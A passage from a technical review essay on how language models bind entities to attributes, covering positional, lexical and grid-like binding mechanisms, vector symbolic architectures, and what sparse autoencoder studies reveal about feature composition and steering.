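The models used all three. In Gemma-2-2B, position determined the answer near the start and end of a 20-group list but accounted for only about 20% of behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby groups, as if the model encoded position only approximately.

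The reflexive mechanism suits questions such as "Who loves tea?" Tim comes before tea, so the model cannot have copied "tea" into Tim's vector while reading from left to right. It needs a pointer to Tim instead. To check that the activations held a pointer and not the answer itself, the team copied activations for an answer, "cod", that did not appear in the first prompt. The model did not output "cod", but it did when they copied activations from one layer later, after retrieval.

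They then combined the mechanisms in a formula that scores each group i:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L · [i = i_L] + w_R · [i = i_R]

The indices i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P that is wider when i_P is near the middle of the list, and each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The team fitted the curve and the weights to the model's behaviour. For Gemma-2-2B on a task about music, the resulting probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. The paper reports this as 95% agreement, which measures how closely the whole distributions match rather than the share of correct answers. A version that put all its weight on the positional group scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely.

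The lexical mechanism uses the name itself as the key, so it does not need a meaningless ID. To find "ale" by looking for Ann, the model presumably has to record Ann at the token "ale". This record would be similar to the slot for the previous character that Bogdan and Lindsey found, so the same model may use pointers and identifiers alongside additive matrix binding.

Wattenberg and Viégas returned to the question themselves with two colleagues. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied how attention heads match a question to the right item. A head computes a query vector q at one token and a key vector k at each candidate, and pays more attention where their inner product is larger. The team compared pairs that matched in some respect, such as order in the list, with pairs that did not:

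ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | no match]

What the two conditions share cancels out, and the main directions of ΔC show where the head encodes the property. In Llama-3.1-8B, order usually took up two or three dimensions and the queried item's identity nine or ten. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention from the correct box to the incorrect one, and swapping both moved most of it.

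### A grid of people and relations

Real texts usually say more than one thing about each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used stories with three entities and four relations, such as the cities where three people were born, live now, would love to live and would hate to live. They numbered the entities and relations in order of appearance, which gave each city a pair of numbers. The second person's current home, for example, might be (2, 2).

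They fitted a linear regression to predict these numbers from the activations at each city, in a middle layer of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Two to five dimensions were enough for an almost perfect fit. Plotted along the two main directions, the cities formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. The addresses in the Algoverse toy transformer, each the sum of an entity part and a relation part, have much the same form.

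The models also used the grid. Dai and colleagues moved a city's activations across the plane and measured how strongly the model favoured that city as the answer. This preference was strongest in the city's own cell and fell smoothly with distance. Shifting the relation coordinate in the question by one step made the model favour the answer for the next relation. Disturbing activations along the grid sharply reduced accuracy, while equally strong changes in random directions had little or no effect.

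The regression worked almost as well when the team replaced 1, 2, 3, 4 with unevenly spaced numbers such as 1, 5, 30, 100, which suggests that the model encodes order rather than exact numbers. Relations with similar meanings had similar coordinates, so the grid reflects some content as well as order. But the grid's location varied with the topic, so a regression fitted to stories about jobs, for example, might do poorly on stories about countries until the team corrected for a constant shift.

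The grid can be used to check what a model has understood. Dai and colleagues used it to predict which of two people an attribute such as "female" belonged to. Their predictions were correct about 95% of the time, whether or not the text matched a gender stereotype.

### When the facts change

All these texts describe a fixed situation. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) returned to the seven boxes but added, removed and moved objects. The model handled an added object with the same order subspace it used for the initial list. When an object was removed, the model marked it with a tag that suppressed it as an answer in general, rather than cancelling its link to one box. The team predicted that this shortcut would cause errors, and then confirmed them.

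The team also looked for an up-to-date record of what each box contained. At the last token, linear probes predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box named in the question. Probes that predicted which box held each object mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time. The model appears to collect the relevant facts only after it has processed the question. A researcher who looks for a box's current contents at earlier tokens may find nothing because the model has not yet computed them.

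### What dictionary learning has found so far

In these tasks, binding information is ordered, low-dimensional and linearly readable, so random identifiers are much less of a worry. But the researchers mostly knew what to look for. Dai and colleagues supplied the entity and relation numbers, while Lee and colleagues chose which pairs counted as matches and left a version without such guidance to future work. The texts were also artificial, and even the stories were templates that another language model had rewritten, although Dai and colleagues could detect the grid in real documents that resembled these stories.

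Lee and colleagues could also see order without labels, in the first few principal components of the queries and keys, which are the directions in which those vectors vary most. This is easier in prompts where little else changes. In ordinary text, an SAE has to separate order from everything else the model represents.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest result from an SAE. It examines latents in Gemma 2 2B that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Researchers had often suspected such latents of being training artefacts. Many came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and some of these pairs seemed to track what a text was about. In one text, one pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

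When the team steered the model with such a pair, the output often moved towards the idea the latent had tracked in that text. A language model judge rated 2–5% of cases unclear when it compared the results with examples from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts.

If an SAE had to cover a space of changing identifiers, one would expect it to learn frequently active latents that come in opposite pairs and have no fixed meaning. However, these latents followed topics over long stretches of text, and nobody has shown that they link a particular person to a particular city. Sun and colleagues say that their findings do not directly prove a binding mechanism, and that the latents might instead represent general properties that are hard to put into words.

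## Binding by multiplication, and how sparse autoencoder research used the paper

Vector symbolic architectures, the third family in the survey, bind vectors by multiplying them or by an operation that plays the same part. The basic version is the outer product:

r = xyᵀ

The outer product xyᵀ is a table of numbers in which row i, column j holds xᵢyⱼ. Let x = (1, 0) stand for the duck and y = (0, 1) for the capybara. Then xyᵀ has a single 1 in its top right corner, while yxᵀ has a single 1 in its bottom left corner, so the table shows which vector came first. Knowing one of the vectors also lets you recover the other. Multiplying xyᵀ by y gives x(yᵀy) = ‖y‖²x, which equals x here because y has length 1.

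The drawback is that two vectors of n numbers produce a table of n² numbers, so a space of 10,000 dimensions would need 100 million numbers for each pair. Wattenberg and Viégas describe much of the literature on these architectures as a bag of tricks for avoiding this growth. The most common trick is to compress the table back into n numbers with a linear map π, so that r = π(xyᵀ), which makes the recovered vectors approximate. One such map, circular convolution, adds up the table's entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. Swapping x and y leaves these sums unchanged, so this version has to mark order another way, such as by binding each item to a role.

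Smolensky's scheme binds items to roles in this way. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 work on such schemes, gives the example of a 3 in the role of numerator. The fraction 3/4 would be f₃pᵀ + f₄qᵀ, where p and q are the vectors for "numerator" and "denominator". After compression it becomes

π(f₃pᵀ) + π(f₄qᵀ)

Since p is fixed, the map from f to π(fpᵀ) is linear, so some matrix A performs it. Another matrix B does the same for q, and the sum is Af₃ + Bf₄. Additive matrix binding is therefore a compressed outer product with fixed roles. Multiplication adds something new only when both members of the pair can vary freely.

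### Binary vectors

Another branch of the family uses strings of zeros and ones. To bind x and y, one rearranges the entries of y by a fixed permutation P and then computes

r = x ⊕ P(y)

where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Let x = 1100 and y = 1010, and let P shift every bit one place to the right, with the last bit moving to the front. Then P(y) = 0101 and r = 1001. XORing r with P(y) gives back x = 1100. XORing r with x gives 0101, and shifting that to the left gives back y = 1010. The opposite order, y ⊕ P(x), gives 1100, so the code distinguishes the two pairs.

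Wattenberg and Viégas say that this method respects the OR function, which one could use to merge two sets of features. If they mean that merging and then binding gives the same result as binding and then merging, a single-bit example shows that it does not. Merging 1 and 0 with OR gives 1, and binding that with 1 by XOR gives 0. Binding each bit with 1 first gives 0 and 1, which merge to 1. The order doesn't matter if an odd number of vectors are merged by majority vote, because XOR with a given bit either leaves all the votes unchanged or flips them all.

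Wattenberg and Viégas thought binary codes worth investigating, even though these codes need very long vectors and look unlike a transformer's activations. They cited work from early 2024 suggesting that networks can compute XORs of sparse features in superposition, and that language models do so in practice. The classic binary schemes only loosely match these findings, because they use dense vectors.

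### From m features to m²

Suppose a network did bind by a compressed outer product. With x = Σ aᵢvᵢ and y = Σ bⱼvⱼ, both built from the same m features, linearity gives

r = π(xyᵀ) = Σ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ)

where the sum runs over every i and every j. This is once again a weighted sum of fixed vectors, so dictionary learning applies to it. But the vectors now stand for pairs, and there are up to m² of them. Additive matrix binding would have produced only 2m.

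Most of these pairs would be too rare to learn. With 1,000 features, there are a million possible pairs. If each feature appears in x once in every 1,000 inputs and equally often in y, and the two members of a pair are independent, each pair appears once in a million inputs. An SAE that needed 1,000 examples to learn something would need a million inputs for a single feature and a billion for a pair. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each half might be common enough to find but the combination too rare.

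The sum also contains more vectors. If 100 features are active in x and 100 in y, 10,000 pair vectors are active at once. If those vectors behave like random directions in a 10,000-dimensional space, the typical interference is about 1, as large as the signal, compared with about 0.14 for additive matrix binding. A network that used products would have to keep far fewer features active.

The pairs that do occur often would cause the opposite problem by filling the catalogue with narrow variants. Wattenberg and Viégas cite Anthropic's 2023 dictionary for a one-layer language model, which had separate latents for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and prepositions in text about poetry, but no general latent for English prepositions. They saw some hope in this because, if such latents form a grid of word types and text types, a method that could factor the grid would recover the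 simpler features and shorten the catalogue. A full grid of a million pairs would reduce to 1,000 features and one rule for combining them.

### Two uses of "dark matter"

In the same month as the workshop, Chris Olah used "dark matter" in a narrower sense in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), to mean features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had not extracted. The SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, yet the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. Most features might then be too rare ever to be extracted.

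In Olah's sense, a missing feature is an ordinary direction that a large enough dictionary with enough data would find. "Inspiring architecture" fits that description too. But Wattenberg and Viégas also count as missing information that more data would not reveal, such as an identifier vector that changes from text to text. Olah's estimate assumes a separate feature for each coffee shop. But if the network composes its representation of a shop from a street, a type of business and so on, it may need far fewer features, and the catalogue would instead lack the rule for combining them.

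### Do trained networks multiply?

The evidence available in 2024 was mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas report that Lewis, Nayak and colleagues looked for these mechanisms in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and got largely negative results in 2022. In 2018, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues found some signs that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, reproduce tensor-like structures.

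Viégas and Wattenberg returned to the question with a colleague in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026). They studied OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on the move lists of 20 million games of Othello. The training data include no description of the board, but earlier researchers had shown that linear probes can recover the whole board from the model's activations. These probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or empty).

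That is a small grid of pair features, and the team tried to factor it. Their probe turns the activations h into a matrix B = M(h), where M is linear, and scores each combination of square s and state c by

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

Here r_s is a learned vector for the square and f_c is a learned vector for the state. With 52 dimensions for the squares and two for the states, the probe was about 99% accurate, like the linear probes, but had 57.5% as many parameters. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible, although the training included no information about which squares were neighbours.

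The compression is smaller than it sounds, because only the differences between a square's three scores affect the prediction. An unrestricted probe therefore needs only 128 directions, compared with 104 for the factored one. Lee and colleagues also edited the model's board by swapping one square–state product for another, and the predicted legal moves changed as they should, with almost no errors. Adding the ordinary linear directions worked about as well, so this test does not favour products over a plain list. The work did show that someone who has the labels can factor a set of pair features. The hope in 2024 was for a method that needs no labels and works on language, where the grid is much larger. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls the number of combinations of grammatical slot and word "hopelessly large" for a system with one concept for each.

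The addresses in the Algoverse toy transformer were almost exact sums of an entity part and a relation part. This is evidence against binding by multiplication, at least in a small language-like task.

### "Red triangle" and the cost of sparsity

Many of the researchers who cited the survey were trying to build better SAEs, and they used it for a different argument. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) cite it, among other works, for "feature composition", in which an SAE merges concepts such as "red" and "triangle" into a single latent for red triangles. They attribute this to the sparsity objective. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) give the same explanation in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* and cite only the survey for it.

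The argument is sound. Suppose the network stores a red triangle as a plain sum, v_red + v_triangle, where the two vectors are at right angles and have length one. An SAE can reconstruct this with two latents of strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It can also use one latent along the sum, with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the merged latent for its lower penalty, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

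Wattenberg and Viégas instead attributed such combined features to the network, which might bind "red" to "triangle" and so create a new vector, π(v_red v_triangleᵀ), that an SAE would be right to find. The sparsity argument came from Demian Till, whom Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues credit in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). That review, which Wattenberg co-authored, also takes up the survey's broader theme, listing as open questions whether SAE features form a mere "bag of features" and whether it is a problem if SAEs find compositions of the true ones. However, it discusses the missing structure mainly in terms of how feature directions lie relative to each other, rather than as binding.

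Till's mechanism does occur. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports experiments on networks that stored two known pairs of mutually exclusive features, like two colours and two shapes. SAEs trained on the networks' activations mostly learned the four combinations. This largely persisted even when 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. The networks contained no binding, so the merged latents came from the SAEs.

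Two colours and two shapes are a special case, though, because there are as many combinations as features. With 100 of each, there would be 10,000 combinations but only 200 features, and the experimenters expected SAEs to go back to learning the true features once each combination became rare. Sparsity therefore explains why SAEs would learn common combinations, but it doesn't explain well why they would learn an unlimited number of rare ones.

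### Different causes, different remedies

If the SAE is at fault, the remedy is to train it differently. Bussmann and colleagues train a nested series of dictionaries, like Russian dolls. The smallest consists of the first m₁ latents, the next of the first m₂, and so on, and each must reconstruct the activations without help from the latents beyond it:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + an auxiliary term

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. The early latents have to serve in every reconstruction, which pushes them towards general concepts and leaves the specific ones to later latents. In an ordinary SAE trained on children's stories, a latent for female words had stopped responding to "Lily" because another latent had taken over that name. The nested design is meant to prevent such gaps. On Gemma-2-2B it reduced them, and it also reduced composition, at a small cost in reconstruction accuracy.

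If the network itself binds features, this repair would be wrong, because a dictionary with only "red" and "triangle" would lose the information about which shape is red. The dictionary would instead need to be factored, or the decoder would need to include products of latents. Polynomial SAEs, introduced in 2026, add such higher-order terms.

The geometry of the latents offers one way to tell the causes apart. If "red triangle" and "red square" are merged sums, they share the component v_red, and the cosine similarity between them is ½. If they are outer products, their inner product is

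(v_red·v_red)(v_triangle·v_square) ≈ 1 × 0 = 0

so they should be nearly orthogonal, provided that the compression roughly preserves angles. Bussmann and colleagues use high similarity between decoder vectors as their measure of composition, which makes it a measure of merged sums. They also cite work by Leask and others, who found that many latents break down into a sparse mixture of more basic directions. Both findings point to sums, at least for the latents involved. Neither could have detected products.

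A more direct test would leave the SAE out. Record the network's average activations h for four descriptions and compute

D = h(red triangle) − h(red square) − h(blue triangle) + h(blue square)

If colour and shape add, their contributions cancel and D is zero. If the network multiplies them, D is π((v_red − v_blue)(v_triangle − v_square)ᵀ), which is generally not zero. A single non-zero D would be weak evidence of multiplication, because a language model presumably has a feature for Red Square in Moscow, and a feature like that could also make D non-zero. A rule estimated from some colours and shapes would be convincing evidence if it predicted D for others. Activation patching could then show whether the model uses that rule.

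### A shovel that is yellow

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested a related prediction on SAEs for real language models. If latents form a simple list of properties, the list for "yellow shovel" should contain everything on the list for "shovel", plus something for yellow.

They first checked that SAEs can behave this way. They built synthetic activations as sums of known features, then compared the latents active for a pair of features with those active for each feature alone. In 50 dimensions the overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means that the latents active for the pair were exactly those active for either feature alone. In 1,000 dimensions the overlap was low for small dictionaries but again came close to 1 for wide enough ones.

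For the real models, they wrote 200 chains of phrases, each starting with a bare noun and then adding compatible adjectives, up to a maximum of five. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active at the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that were active for the noun alone. This share grew with the number of adjectives and was often larger in deeper layers. The pattern was broadly similar across eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B.

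Some of the loss occurs because the SAEs for GPT-2 allow only a fixed number of active latents, so any new one must push out an old one. But the effect also appeared in SAEs without that limit. The tendency of specific latents to take over from general ones does not seem to be the main cause either, because the Gemma SAEs showed the same trend despite using the nested design that should reduce it. Bolik and colleagues also added random SAE directions to the activations to test whether interference alone would switch off as many latents. In the Gemma models it sometimes did in early and middle layers, but it did not reproduce the growth of the loss with depth.

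In the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active earlier in the computation, usually at the noun. The model may have already moved or used the information by then.

Alternatively, many of the lost latents may never have described the shovel. In "This is a shovel", the word before the noun is "a". If a slot at the noun's token records the previous word, adding an adjective replaces "a" in that slot, and the latents that represented "a" there should disappear. This would fit the finding that the first adjective usually caused the largest loss, since each later one only changed which adjective came before the noun. The loss would then also be a sign of additive matrix binding. A control that swapped "a" for "my" or "the" would help show how much of the loss comes from the neighbouring word.

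### When effects don't add up

Even if a list of latents describes the activations well, the latents' effects on the model's output may not be additive. Ma, Mei and Sala measured this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026), without reference to the survey. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed various subsets and recorded how the output changed. They fitted two models of these changes, one in which each latent has its own fixed effect and another that adds a term for every pair.

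Across 18 combinations of language model and task, the simple version ranked unseen subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual effects. Adding pair terms improved the ranking in all 18 and raised the average to 0.996. Effects were also more additive with the SAE's directions than with random rotations of them in every combination. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, individual effects left about 2% of the variation unexplained with the SAE's directions and 12% with rotated ones.

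Steering was much less predictable. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, applied them in 1,024 combinations and measured the response on 1,400 exam-style questions:

| Prediction from | Rank correlation | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Individual effects | 0.587 | 64% |
| Individual effects and pairs | 0.779 | 39% |

Someone who tests steering vectors one at a time may therefore learn little about what several will do together. But these interactions do not show that the network binds features by multiplication, because the layers after the intervention are non-linear and can make two features stored as a plain sum strengthen or cancel each other's effects. In most of the comparisons, the unexplained share was smaller at later layers, where less computation remained, and the same was true of the rotated directions. So at least part of the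 interaction comes from how the network uses its features, however it stores them.
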